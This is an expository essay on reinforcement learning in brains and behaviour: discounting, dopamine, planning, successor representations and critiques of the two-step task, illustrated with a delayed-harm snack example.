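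*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) shows in a model that averaging learners with different constant discount rates produces a rate that is high over short delays and lower over long ones, as it tends to be in people and animals. Given a choice between 10 now and 13 one step later, the average of the two learners above values the options at 10 and 9.1, so it takes the 10. If both options are ten steps further away, the values become 1.75 and 2.04, so it prefers to wait for the 13. The same reversal could lead someone to resolve at breakfast to skip dessert and then eat it at dinner, without any model-based planning.

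It is unclear whether mice or people choose by averaging over these neurons. Masset and colleagues found no correlation between the discounting they measured in neurons and the discounting visible in how the mice licked while waiting.

In rats, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found that dopamine signals reflect the longest horizons in the ventral striatum and the shortest in the dorsolateral striatum. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* shows two example neurons from the monkey midbrain. One, in the deeper, ventromedial part, had a discount factor of 0.66. The other, in the dorsolateral part, had a discount factor of 0 and responded only to the immediate reward. In their two-system account, Daw and colleagues placed stored values in the dorsolateral striatum. If that region has the shortest horizon, the stored-value learner may be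 more short-sighted than their theory requires.

Horizons can also change with experience. The Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025) describes work by Margarida Sousa, Joe Paton and colleagues, which *Nature* published alongside the Harvard and Geneva study. They also found relatively patient and impatient dopamine neurons in mice, and when rewards usually came late, the neurons became more sensitive to delayed rewards. Extrapolating from the figure of 0.56 is therefore risky, since mice that never wait more than ten seconds have little use for a longer horizon.

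### Rewards that come further apart

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that over a wide range of trial spacings, mice given more trials in the same total time did not learn more. This contradicts the temporal-difference rule with a fixed learning rate, which implies that more repetitions mean more learning. Thirsty mice heard a short tone about a second before they received sugar water. With 60 seconds between trials, they took an average of 94 trials to start licking at the tone. With 600 seconds between trials, they took about 9. The total time was about the same, so the mice learned as quickly with a tenth as many trials.

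The pattern held for gaps of 30 to 600 seconds, and for shocks as well as sugar. Burke and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The number of trials per day did not explain the pattern, because mice given only six trials a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly per trial as mice given fifty. Learning depended on the gap between rewards rather than the gap between tones. When only half the tones led to sugar, mice needed about half as many rewards to learn. The pattern broke down at a gap of one hour, when mice took 3.6 trials to learn instead of the predicted 1.3.

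Burke and colleagues take this as evidence against the temporal-difference account of dopamine. They favour a model in which the learner looks back at each reward and updates its record of how often the cue came before rewards. A temporal-difference model with a scaled learning rate came close to fitting the behaviour, but they object that the theory doesn't explain why the rate should scale. If they are right, counting repetitions overstates how much a daily snacker learns compared with an occasional one. The experiment doesn't address learning about late harms, though, because it varied how often the tone and sugar were paired but kept the delay between them at about a second in every group.

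### Tonight's illness and next year's weight

A person can learn from experience that a food made her ill tonight. She learns this most easily when the food is new to her and the illness is unmistakable. When a familiar cake gives her mild heartburn, she learns the connection more slowly, over many evenings, if at all.

None of these mechanisms, over the delays at which researchers have tested them, would teach her about weight gained over months. Dopamine marks synapses that were active seconds ago. Taste aversion needs a bout of illness to reactivate the flavour, and gaining weight doesn't cause one. A learner that works backwards from outcomes has no clear outcome to start from. The hippocampus keeps memories for years, but it would have to single out a few hundred unremarkable slices of cake. A discount factor very close to 1 wouldn't link the weight to the cake either.

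Dayan's early estimate is the only mechanism with no obvious limit on the delay it can bridge, because it is available before the outcome occurs. For example, an inborn distaste for fattening food would teach people to avoid it from the first bite, however late the harm came. People instead have an inborn liking for sweet food, because sweetness signals energy.

She can also shorten the delay by weighing herself every morning, which gives her a noisy reading within a day of eating the cake. But a half-kilo gain bothers her because she already knows what it means, and it would not punish a learner that has only its own rewards to go by.

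## How planning handles a delayed cost

The woman in the kitchen worries about a half-kilo gain because she can predict what many such gains lead to. A planner makes predictions like this at the moment of choice, so it needs a transition model and an estimate of each outcome's value, but not a memory trace that lasts from eating the cake to the harm.

### The calculation

To look one step ahead, the planner computes the value of taking action a in state s as follows:

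Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the value of that state. Σ sums over all the states that could follow. Suppose eating cake brings +4 now, then leads to a bad night worth −6 with probability 0.6 and otherwise to an ordinary night worth 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, eating the cake is worth 4 − 0.95 × 0.6 × 6, or +0.58.

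The temporal-difference update uses almost the same expression, r + γV′, but V′ is the value of the one next state the learner reached, whereas the planner averages over the values of all the states it might reach, without visiting any of them.

To look further ahead, the planner works out each V(s′) by applying the formula again from s′, usually on the assumption that it will take the best action available there. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, a 2026 paper, gives this recursive rule under its usual name, the Bellman equation. If the planner's later actions follow a fixed policy, the repeated steps unroll into a sum, which *Reward Bases* writes as:

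V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + γ³T³r + …

Here r lists the expected reward in every state, and T is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other. Tr is then the expected reward one step ahead, T²r the expected reward two steps ahead, and so on.

In the snack example, with γ = 0.99, a planner that doesn't know about the harm ten steps later predicts a reward of +2 followed by ten rewards of zero, so it eats. When someone tells it about the −3, one term in the sum changes, the total becomes 2 − 3γ¹⁰, or about −0.71, and the planner abstains that same evening. The one-step model-free learner needed at least eleven repetitions and had to experience the harm each time.

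The planner can still choose badly if its model is inaccurate. If the model gives the harm a 70% chance of following the snack, the snack's total value is about +0.10 and the planner eats it. It declines the snack only if that probability is above about 74%. The same can happen if the planner learned its model from evenings on which the ten later states looked the same with or without the snack. The model then predicts −3 half the time after either action, so the planner subtracts 1.36 from the value of each, the same amount as in the stored values, and chooses the snack. A warning that the snack causes the harm would add the missing link to the model.

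### Why the search stops early

If the simulation ends at step nine, the planner adds up +2 and nine zeros and eats the snack, as the model-free learner does. The −3 is still in its model but isn't included in the sum. A person could therefore know that a snack does harm, choose by planning, and still eat it.

Planners stop searching early because each extra step multiplies the number of futures to consider. A planner can search a few steps and then look up a stored value for the state it has reached. This helps only if that value already reflects the delayed cost. In the best case from the earlier example, with a learning rate of 1, a planner that simulates the first three states and looks up the value of the fourth gets the right answer after seven repetitions instead of eleven.

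Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, studied which possible futures people leave out when they plan. Forty-six volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two buttons. From any given box, each button always led to the same next box, and each move won or lost a known amount (+140, +20, −20 or a large loss). The volunteers had to plan sequences of two to eight moves, and on half the trials they entered the whole sequence before making any move.

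The large loss was −140 for one group, −100 for another and −70 for a third. The −140 group could ignore everything beyond the loss without lowering their best possible total, because an equally good route always avoided it. Doing the same lowered the best possible total most for the −70 group, whose best route often went through the loss to a larger gain.

Huys and colleagues then compared models of how the volunteers searched. A model that examined every sequence to the end correctly predicted 77% of the volunteers' moves. Adding a fixed chance of stopping at each step improved the fit, and adding a separate chance of stopping after a large loss improved it again. In 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere. The chance of stopping after a large loss was no lower in the groups whose results suffered from stopping, so Huys and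 colleagues regard this pruning as a Pavlovian reflex. The volunteers weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but the evidence for pruning remained after allowing for this.

The best model, which matched 91% of choices, also included a tendency to move to boxes that had usually been followed by high rewards. One box was often on the way to the +140 reward. When people had one move left and could no longer reach that reward, they still went to that box about 40% of the time and lost 20, although looking one step ahead was enough to see that the other button would have gained them 20.

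Pruning after a loss cannot explain why someone overlooks the harm from a snack, because the snack starts with a gain. It could explain why someone overlooks the benefits of something that starts badly, such as giving up cigarettes. Going to bed slightly hungry is probably too mild a loss to trigger pruning, since people in the experiment accepted a loss of 20 on 90% of the occasions when it opened the way to the large reward.

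The general tendency to stop is more relevant to the snack. In the models, a search that stops counts everything beyond that point as zero. If the chance of stopping is 5% at each step, the search reaches step ten about 60% of the time, and the snack's average value is about +0.38. A planner who searched to the end with a γ of about 0.94 instead of 0.99 would get the same average. Someone who fitted a discount factor to her choices could easily mistake shallow search for impatience.

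How far ahead people search also depends on the prefrontal cortex. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* reports that patients with damage to the lower middle part of this region searched less deeply in the board game Four-in-a-Row and tended to overlook relevant information. A simpler task that required looking at most two steps ahead did not distinguish them from the control groups, and no group showed evidence of model-based planning in it.

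### Brain activity at the moment of choice

Good choices in such games show that people use knowledge of what leads to what, but not when they use it. Someone could use it when a reward arrives, by crediting every action that would have led to that reward, and then have nothing to simulate later.

Brain scans of 20 volunteers provide some evidence that people look ahead when they choose. In each round of a game, the volunteers chose between two faces or between two tools. One face and one tool always led to pictures of scenes, and the other face and tool always led to pictures of body parts. The volunteers then chose one of these pictures, which might pay money, with chances that drifted over time. After a win that began with a face, a player who uses the structure of the game will favour the tool that leads to the same kind of picture. The volunteers did this to some extent, though a win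 affected their next choice more if the next round began with the same pair.

Scenes and body parts activate different visual regions, so the experimenters could look for signs of a destination before it appeared. On 68 of the 272 rounds, grey boxes replaced the expected pictures, which ensured that the activity was not a response to seeing them. The more model-based a volunteer's choices were, the more active the region for the chosen destination was relative to the region for the other one (p = 0.036). Volunteers with more of this activity also had weaker model-free prediction errors in the putamen, part of the striatum. The sample was small and the destination was only one step away, so it is unclear whether people simulate a chain of ten steps the same way.

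### Storing predicted states

A learner can also avoid most of the simulation by storing predictions of states instead of values. The long sum in *Reward Bases* can be regrouped:

V = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = Mr

Multiplying r by the table I leaves r unchanged. M, the *successor representation*, holds the discounted number of visits the learner expects to make to each state from each starting state. After the snack, the expected discounted number of visits to the harmful tenth state is γ¹⁰, or about 0.904. Multiplying this by −3 and adding the immediate +2 gives −0.71 again, without a search.

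If the learner finds out that the harm is −5 instead of −3, the snack's value drops at once to about −2.52. But suppose the learner formed M when snacks were harmless and now finds out that they lead to the harmful state. The relevant entry in M is still 0, so the snack keeps its value of +2 until M changes.

*Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* explains that temporal-difference learning can build M by correcting predictions of states much as it corrects predictions of reward. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* concludes more broadly that choices that look model-based may come from mechanisms similar to those of model-free learning. When temporal-difference learning builds M, M has the same difficulty with delay as stored values. With one-step updates, the prediction of the tenth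 state moves back toward the snack by one state per repetition.

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) tested whether people adapt more easily to changed rewards than to changed connections. In their first experiment, 58 people watched sequences of three pictures. Two opening pictures each led through a middle picture to a final one, and one of the final pictures carried the larger reward. The experimenters then changed the sequences and showed people only the middle and final pictures. In some games, the two final rewards swapped places. In others, each middle picture now led to the other's final picture. Either change reverses which opening picture is better. A full planner should adapt to both equally well. A learner with only stored values should adapt to neither, because it has not revisited the opening pictures since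 the change.

People changed their preferences in both cases, but more when the rewards had swapped than when the connections had. They also took longer to answer when the connections had swapped. Momennejad and colleagues could reproduce this pattern with a mixture of the successor representation and full planning, but not with either alone.

Another possible explanation is that people are worse at learning connections than rewards. A second experiment tested this with a game set in a castle, using data from 88 people. In one condition, a large new reward appeared in a room that players could already reach but had no reason to visit. Only a reward had changed, but M still predicted visits to the room that players used to prefer. People switched their first move less often than when existing rewards swapped, and about as often as when the available routes changed. This supports the successor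 representation, but researchers still consider the other explanation. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, published in October 2026, includes simulations of a planner that learns rewards three times as fast as connections.

If people treat health warnings the same way, they should adjust more readily to news that heartburn is dangerous than to news that cake causes it. This is an extrapolation, because the participants learned about the changes by seeing them, not from verbal warnings.

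### Are better planners more patient?

A planner can search to the end and still be impatient if its discount factor is low. But some theorists think much of what looks like impatience comes from the difficulty of simulating the future.

According to one theory, people discount the future because they have to search it for rewarding situations, and distant ones are harder to find. Anything that makes the future easier to search should then make people more patient.

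*Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice* starts instead from noise. If a simulated outcome is unreliable, a sensible decision-maker moves the estimate towards what it would have expected anyway. Suppose that expectation is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay d. The estimate is then:

true value ÷ (1 + kd)

where k is larger when simulation is noisier. With k = 0.1 per step, a cost of −3 ten steps away counts as only −1.5, and the snack looks worth +0.5 to someone with no preference for earlier rewards at all. The paper adds that people can reduce the noise by making an effort, and should do so when more is at stake. This would explain why they discount large rewards less steeply than small ones.

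Both theories suggest that people who plan more should be more willing to wait. Solway, Lohrenz and Montague (2017) tested this in 168 people in *Simulating future value in intertemporal choice*. Each person did the two-step task, a game that separates planned from model-free choice, and chose between hypothetical sums of money now and larger sums later. The researchers analysed two studies separately and together, using eight combinations of statistical models each time. None of the 24 analyses showed a relationship between planning and discounting.

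Some people in the first study did the two tasks as many as 674 days apart. But discount rates tend to be stable over a year, and the 51 people in the second study, who did both tasks on the same day, showed no link either. Solway and colleagues point out that a planner has no reason to wait if it predicts a bleak or uncertain future in which it may never enjoy the later reward. In earlier drug studies, L-DOPA, which raises dopamine levels, increased both planning and discounting, which hinted at the opposite relationship.

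In a later experiment, participants chose between real payments, and 32 of them also did the two-step task. The researchers used response times as well as choices to separate a general leaning towards one option from the speed at which people built up evidence about the particular sums and delays on offer. Planning again had no detectable correlation with the ordinary discount rate (−0.07), and it didn't correlate reliably with the general leaning, but it correlated at 0.33 with the speed of building up evidence. The reported p-value of 0.033 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on 32 people would give about 0.07. This is a reason to run a larger study, but it doesn't overturn the null result from 168 people.

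### Imagining future events

Experimenters can also test whether thinking about the future makes people more patient. In a typical study, participants list events they expect, such as a holiday or a wedding, and imagine one of them before choosing between money now and more money later. In *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit combined 174 results from 48 articles and found an average shift towards patience of 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.55). Unpublished experiments supplied 16% of the results, and the effect remained after further corrections for publication bias. It was larger when the imagined events were vivid or related to the delayed option, and in groups prone to impulsive choice, such as people with obesity.

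In a direct replication, *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting* retested three ways of changing people's patience, and only imagining future events worked. Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *A fragile effect*, found that recalling past events made people more patient only on some measures and in some comparisons. *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* (2025) reports that imagining future events had no significant effect on how people valued years of life.

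It is less clear that imagining a future event works by improving the planner's prediction. A wedding in two months doesn't change what an extra five euros will buy, so imagining it shouldn't affect a planner that already weighs the right outcomes. The effect also depends on whether the imagined event is pleasant. *A meta-analysis of the effects of episodic future thinking on delay discounting*, which covers 47 studies, gives an effect of 0.64 for positive events and −0.03 for neutral or negative ones. If imagining worked by improving prediction, negative events should help too.

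Rösch and colleagues note that people with amnesia from damage to the medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus, have severe difficulty imagining future events, yet discount delayed money about as steeply as other people. Imagining an event first makes other people more patient, but it does not have this effect in these patients. Ordinary patience about money therefore does not seem to require vivid simulation. Rats may differ, since *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* cites several studies in which hippocampal damage made them discount more steeply. But as Solway and colleagues observe, animals in such experiments usually face the same delays and rewards repeatedly, whereas people face a new offer each time, so the two kinds of test may not measure the same process.

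The evidence for food is encouraging but comes mostly from the laboratory. *It will be worth it, in the end*, a 2026 review, describes one study in which imagining future events reduced the calories people ate in a food court. The results for money suggest that picturing next summer's holiday would help a dieter more than picturing a diagnosis of diabetes, even though the diagnosis is the cost that her planning has to include.

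## The two-step task and the case for two systems in people

Much of the evidence that people both plan and use stored values comes from one laboratory game, the *two-step task*. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced it in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*. Daw and Dayan, who were on that team, had also written the 2005 proposal. A devaluation experiment changes the worth of an outcome only once, but in the two-step task the worth of the options drifts continually, so one session gives about two hundred small tests of the same kind.

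### One trial of the game

The player sees two Tibetan characters, here called A and B, and has two seconds to pick one. The choice leads to one of two second-stage states, pink or blue. A leads to pink 70% of the time and blue 30%, and B does the reverse. These probabilities never change. In either state, the player picks between two further characters and then wins a coin or gets nothing. Each of the four second-stage characters has its own chance of paying, which drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

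Suppose a player values every option at 0.5. She picks A, lands in the blue state by a rare transition, picks a character there and wins. If a win counts as 1 and her learning rate is 0.5, the value of that character rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.75. The best option in the pink state is still worth 0.5.

A model-free learner credits A because A came before the win. The size of the credit depends on the eligibility trace. With λ = 1, the stored value of A also rises to 0.75, and with λ = 0.57 it rises to about 0.64. The value of B stays at 0.5, so the learner now favours repeating A.

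A planner works out where each choice is likely to lead:

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The model-based learner switches to B, although choosing B has never led to a reward. Similarly, someone whose bus is diverted past an excellent bakery would next time catch the bus that normally goes there.

If the win had followed a common transition to the pink state, the planner's two numbers would have swapped and both learners would have repeated A. The learners lean toward different choices only after rare transitions. After a trial without a win, each learner leans the opposite way, as long as the character that gave no win had been the better one in its state.

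| Previous trial | Model-free learner leans towards | Planner leans towards |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeating | Repeating |
| Rare transition, win | Repeating | Switching |
| Common transition, no win | Switching | Switching |
| Rare transition, no win | Switching | Repeating |

### The hybrid model

Real players might do some of both. The standard model therefore gives each first-stage option a weighted average of its two values, which Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019) write out in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*:

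net value = (1 − w) × stored value + w × planned value + p (if the player chose this option last time)

The *planning weight*, w, runs from 0 for pure model-free choice to 1 for pure planning. The term p captures the tendency to repeat the previous choice regardless of its outcome. Another parameter sets how consistently the player picks the option with the higher net value.

With w = 0.39 and λ = 0.57, the player in the example has net values of about 0.62 for A and 0.57 for B, before any bonus for repetition. She still favours A, and would favour B only if w were above about 0.59. Because people choose inconsistently, one choice is weak evidence about w. With typical values for the remaining parameters, she would pick A again about 69% of the time, largely because of the tendency to repeat. Researchers estimate w by finding the parameter values that make a person's whole sequence of choices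 most probable.

The planner in this model looks only one step ahead, from the first choice to the coloured state, and then uses values that the player learned by trial and error for the characters there. This combines short search with stored values, as described earlier for longer problems.

### What 17 people did

Daw and colleagues scanned 17 adults while each played 201 trials. The players had already practised for 50 trials with other symbols. They knew that each first-stage character led mainly to one of the two states, but had to learn which one. They also knew that the chances of winning would change. They received 20 pence for each pound coin they won on the screen.

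The simplest analysis compares how often people repeated their first choice after each of the four kinds of trial. A win made repetition more likely overall, which is the sign of stored values. The effect of a win also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, which is the sign of planning. Both effects were statistically significant across the group (p < 0.00005 for each) but less consistent in individuals. The first was reliably present in 14 people and the second in 10, and only 7 people clearly showed both.

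When the team fitted the hybrid model, the median planning weight was 0.39, and the middle half of the group lay between 0.29 and 0.59. Across the group, the hybrid fitted better than either learner alone. Within individuals, the evidence for stored values was much stronger than the evidence for planning. Removing stored values made the fit significantly worse for 14 people, while removing planning did so for only 5. A less strict Bayesian comparison favoured the hybrid over pure model-free learning in 11 people.

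The figure of 0.39 also depends on how one fits the model. For the brain analysis, the team refitted the same choices, letting only w differ between people, and the average w was 0.51. It would therefore be unwise to take 0.39 to mean that people are 39% model-based.

### Mixed signals in the striatum

Many earlier studies had found activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, that followed prediction errors, and researchers attributed this activity to the model-free learner. Daw and colleagues designed the scanning part of their study to test that interpretation. If it was correct, the activity should not depend on the structure of the game, even in a player who took that structure into account when choosing.

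Prediction errors computed from stored values explained some of the striatal activity, but adding the planner's predictions explained it better. At least in the right ventral striatum, players whose activity fitted the planner's predictions more closely also tended to have a higher w in their choices (a correlation of about 0.53). Daw and colleagues wrote that the results "challenge the notion of a separate model-free learner". The paper nevertheless became the standard citation for two systems working side by side.

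They suggested that a planner might help to train the stored values. Errors in planned predictions would adjust the same habits that ordinary rewards adjust, so the brain could later make the choices that planning favored without planning again. The experiment did not test this idea. The part of the signal that reflected planning also may not have come from dopamine, because a scanner measures blood flow, which reflects several kinds of input to the striatum.

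Other researchers have since argued that flaws in this type of analysis probably created the mixture. They found no model-free prediction errors in the ventral striatum when they used methods they consider more appropriate. On either interpretation, the ventral striatum does not seem to contain a model-free learner that works on its own.

### Distraction and practice

If planning needs attention and working memory, people should rely more on stored values when both are occupied. Otto, Gershman and colleagues (2013) tested this in *The Curse of Planning* by giving people a demanding second task during the game, and participants' choices became more model-free. This experiment manipulated one component of the mixture, whereas Daw and colleagues had only estimated the mixture.

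Another possible explanation is that distracted players still plan but forget which transition occurred. A player may remember that she picked A and won, but not which colour came in between. Her best guess is then that the common transition occurred, so she will repeat A, as a model-free learner would.

The effect of distraction also depends on experience. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* (2015), Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues found in two studies that a second task no longer impaired planning in people who had already trained on the game for 768 trials over three days. So people can plan in a familiar setting while handling other demands, and we can't conclude that the woman is choosing from stored values just because she is distracted at nine in the evening.

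Practice does not seem to shift people towards habit either. In Grosskurth, Bach and colleagues (2019), *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control*, 20 people played 201 trials a week for five weeks. The researchers had hoped that training would strengthen planning, but found no substantial change in either direction. Unlike the long training that makes rats insensitive to a food's value, the two-step task keeps changing which choices are rewarded, so people still have a reason to plan ahead.

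The original two-step task may give people little reason to plan. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated it and found that a planner earned no more than a model-free learner. The chances of winning drift slowly and stay within a fairly narrow range, so knowing the task's structure adds little reward. A low w, the weight given to planning, may therefore mean that someone saw no point in planning, so it is poor evidence that they couldn't.

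### Single neurons in monkeys

Brain scans average over very many cells, but Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*, recorded from 661 single neurons while two rhesus macaques played a version of the two-step task for juice. The neurons were in two frontal regions, the anterior cingulate cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and in two parts of the striatum, the caudate and the putamen. In simulations of this version, a planner earned only about 4.5% more reward than a model-free learner.

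The monkeys' choices fitted a mixture of the two systems in which planning dominated. In each of the four regions as a whole, activity followed both the planned and the stored values of the first-stage options. The signal for planned values was stronger in every region except the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, where the two signals did not differ reliably. The share of neurons that followed only planned values ranged from 19% in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex to 30% in the anterior cingulate. Neurons that followed both kinds of value made up 18% of those in the anterior cingulate and 4% to 8% in the other regions.

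The timing of neural activity also hinted at planning. The number of anterior cingulate neurons that tracked planned values rose above chance about 0.3 seconds before the first two options appeared, while the number that tracked stored values did so only afterward. After a common transition, caudate neurons responded more positively to the value of the first-stage option the monkey had chosen, but after a rare transition this reversed, and they responded more positively to the value of the option it had turned down, which normally leads to the state the monkey had just reached. A learner that knew nothing about the task's structure would have no reason to reverse its response.

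Neurons in both parts of the striatum also responded positively to the current reward and negatively to the previous one. A prediction error has this form, because a good result raises the expectation with which the next result is compared. But Miranda and colleagues point out that planners and model-free learners both use this error to update the second-stage values when the reward arrives, so the error alone does not show that a learner is model-free. The researchers had expected stored values to be more prominent in the striatum than they were.

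The two monkeys had trained extensively before the recordings, which may have shifted both their behaviour and their neural activity towards planning. Miranda and colleagues also warn that a sophisticated model-free learner, able to recognise hidden situations such as "blue is being rewarded at the moment", can produce signals that look like planning. A reviewer noted, in comments *eLife* published with the paper, that recordings cannot show which of these signals drive the choices, and the researchers agreed. The recordings do show that both kinds of value can be read from the same regions, and sometimes from the same cells. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the frontal cortex plans and the striatum keeps the stored values.

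### Planners with the wrong model

In the blog post *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare describe how they came across the most serious objection to the human evidence by accident. They were using their own two-step task to study habits. In their data, winning sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice, which neither model-free nor model-based learning predicts. They concluded that the participants had misunderstood the task, and rewrote the instructions as a story.

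In one version, the player is a musician who flies on a magic carpet to one of two mountains and plays the flute for genies. Each carpet normally flies to its own mountain, but strong winds sometimes force it to land on the other. The genies' taste for music changes over time. The probabilities are the same as in the original game, but the wind now explains the rare transitions, and the player can see that it has nothing to do with her choice. A second version uses spaceships.

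*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2020) reports that people given these instructions made mainly model-based choices, with little, if any, simple model-free influence. Their 2018 poster gives early figures for 45 people. The median w was 0.76 with one story and 0.79 with the other, compared with 0.39 in the original 17 people and 0.27 in 206 people who had played the original design online for Kool and colleagues. The studies tested different people in different settings, so the instructions may not account for the whole gap. Kool's players also had a cover story, which suggests that explaining the rare transitions matters more than having a story.

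Feher da Silva and Hare then showed how a pure planner could be misclassified as a hybrid. One of their simulated players wrongly believed that one first-stage symbol was unlucky, so it halved the value of whatever came after that symbol. Another learned quickly after common transitions (a learning rate of 0.8) and slowly after rare ones (0.2), as though an accidental win counted for less. Neither stored values for the first-stage options, yet the standard analyses classified both as partly model-free.

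With the numbers used above, a win by a common transition raises the second player's value for the winning character from 0.5 to 0.9, and this planner prefers to repeat its first choice by 0.16. After a win by a rare transition, the value rises only to 0.6, and the planner prefers to switch by 0.04. After a loss, the other character in that state is still worth 0.5, so the planner has no preference. Averaged over the two kinds of transition, winning makes this planner more likely to repeat its first choice, and the analysis counts this average effect as model-free. With equal learning rates, the two preferences would be 0.10 in opposite directions and would cancel.

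There is also some direct evidence that misconceptions influenced people's choices. In the spaceship game, several different first-stage pictures had the same meaning. If people had stored a value for each picture, a win should have had less effect when the next trial showed a different picture. The effect was about the same, which suggests that the remaining apparent model-free influence came from people's beliefs about the game.

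### Replies and a replication

*Active inference and the two-step task*, a 2022 reanalysis of several datasets, also found much more planning in the carpet and spaceship data than in the other datasets. It used the same players' choices, so it confirms the earlier calculation but is not a new experiment.

In 2022, researchers at the Autonomous University of Madrid repeated the carpet study with the same story and instructions, and registered their plan in advance. Their 59 students behaved like hybrids. Both w and the regression's measure of planning were significantly lower than in the original study, which had 24 participants. Excluding the few students who failed questions about the rules made no real difference. The effect of winning, which measures model-free choice, was somewhat larger than in the original, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The replication is therefore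 better evidence that good instructions don't guarantee nearly pure planning than it is of how much model-free choice remains.

A quiz about the rules would not detect every wrong model of the task, because someone could answer every question about carpets and winds correctly and still give less weight to a win that followed a rare transition.

The Madrid team tested another 59 students on a version of the game in which each option stayed in one place instead of swapping sides at random as usual, so the same symbol always went with the same hand movement. The effect of winning was larger in this group, though the difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.039), and w did not differ. The researchers think that part of what the task measures as model-free is a link between a symbol and a movement, which need not involve a stored value.

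A reply from August 2026, *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, avoids the problem of wrong models more neatly. It reanalyses a 2023 experiment that used story instructions and told participants explicitly that an option's position on the screen did not affect its reward. Participants were still more likely to choose the same position again after a win, which a planner who believed the instructions would have no reason to do. Some may not have believed them, but a false belief about screen position is less plausible than confusion about rare transitions. This seems the best evidence so far that some learning from reward happens regardless of what people know about the game. But it concerns a trivial feature of the display, and doesn't show that such learning has much influence when something important is at stake.

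In the same 2023 experiment, instructions that improved planning also reduced mental effort. Planning is usually thought to take more effort than model-free choice, so that people plan only when the benefit justifies it. If a clear model of the game makes it easier, some of the effort attributed to planning in earlier studies may have come from confusion about the task.

Instructions clearly change behaviour in this game. Castro Rodrigues et al. (2022), who studied people playing without an explanation of the structure, interpret Feher da Silva and Hare's result as showing that better explanations shift people towards planning. The disagreement is over how to explain the remaining behaviour. Feher da Silva and Hare argue that people build many different models, which a simple split into two kinds of learning cannot describe. Their simulations show that confused planners can look like hybrids,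 which is reason to doubt any claim that rests on w alone, but they do not establish that most people who look like hybrids are confused planners.

### How well w measures a person

Even if the hybrid model were correct, w would be a poor measure of an individual at the usual length of the game. Shahar and colleagues examined 554 people aged 14 to 24 who had played twice, typically about a year and a half apart. The two estimates of w correlated at only 0.16 when the researchers fitted each person separately, and at 0.21 when the fit also drew on the rest of the group. Real changes in the players may have lowered these correlations, but the estimates were also imprecise. When the researchers simulated players with known values of w and fitted 200 trials from each, the estimates correlated at only 0.61 with the true values. They needed about 1,000 trials per player to raise this to 0.82. Of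 31 earlier studies with the same design, 25 had run 201 trials or fewer.

The measure of planning is noisy because it is a difference between differences. It compares the effect of transition type (common or rare) after a win with the same effect after no win, and each of the four averages adds noise. Rare transitions also provide less data by design. Shahar and colleagues estimate that the simple regression measure needs about 350 trials to be reasonably consistent within a session.

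They found that response times help estimate w. Planners tend to reach the better state by a common transition, and they choose quickly there because one option usually stands out. In simulations, using response times as well as choices raised the correlation between true and estimated w after 200 trials from 0.61 to 0.90. In real players, however, adding response times to the model left the correlation between estimates from the two occasions at 0.20 or below. A statistical factor that combined a choice score and a response-time score had a correlation of 0.75 between occasions. That factor may measure something broader than planning, because a person who merely notices that a transition is unusual may also slow down.

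Grosskurth and colleagues report higher reliability, up to 0.95, but that figure is for an average over five sessions and corresponds to about 0.79 for a single session. They also tested only 20 people, with sessions a week apart, and fitted all the sessions together. Repeated testing over a few weeks probably gives a steadier estimate, but few studies can do it.

The noise matters most for studies that compare people. According to simulations by Shahar and colleagues, a study with 100 people in each of two groups, 200 trials each and a medium-sized true difference in w would detect that difference only 11% of the time, even using response times. With 500 people in each group, it would do so 53% of the time. Noise also makes correlations look smaller. If estimates of w correlate at 0.61 with the true values, a true correlation of 0.3 between planning and another trait will appear as 0.18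 at most. The failure of Solway and colleagues to find a link between planning and patience is therefore weaker evidence against a link than it first seemed. They would probably have detected a strong link but could have missed a modest one.

Group averages are more reliable than individual scores because errors in the individual estimates partly cancel. We can reasonably trust that a second task lowered planning on average and still doubt that we can learn much about one person, including how she eats, from her score of 0.3 or 0.6.

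### A game that lasts seconds

The reward in the two-step task arrives a few seconds after the first choice, and no harm follows later. A model-free player goes wrong because she credits the wrong first choice after a rare transition, not because she is impatient or fails to notice a late harm. Even if her w were reliably measured as 0, she could still learn from late harms such as heartburn. The task tests the first of the three claims about people and diets, that people have two ways of choosing, but it has almost no bearing on whether one of those ways neglects the future.

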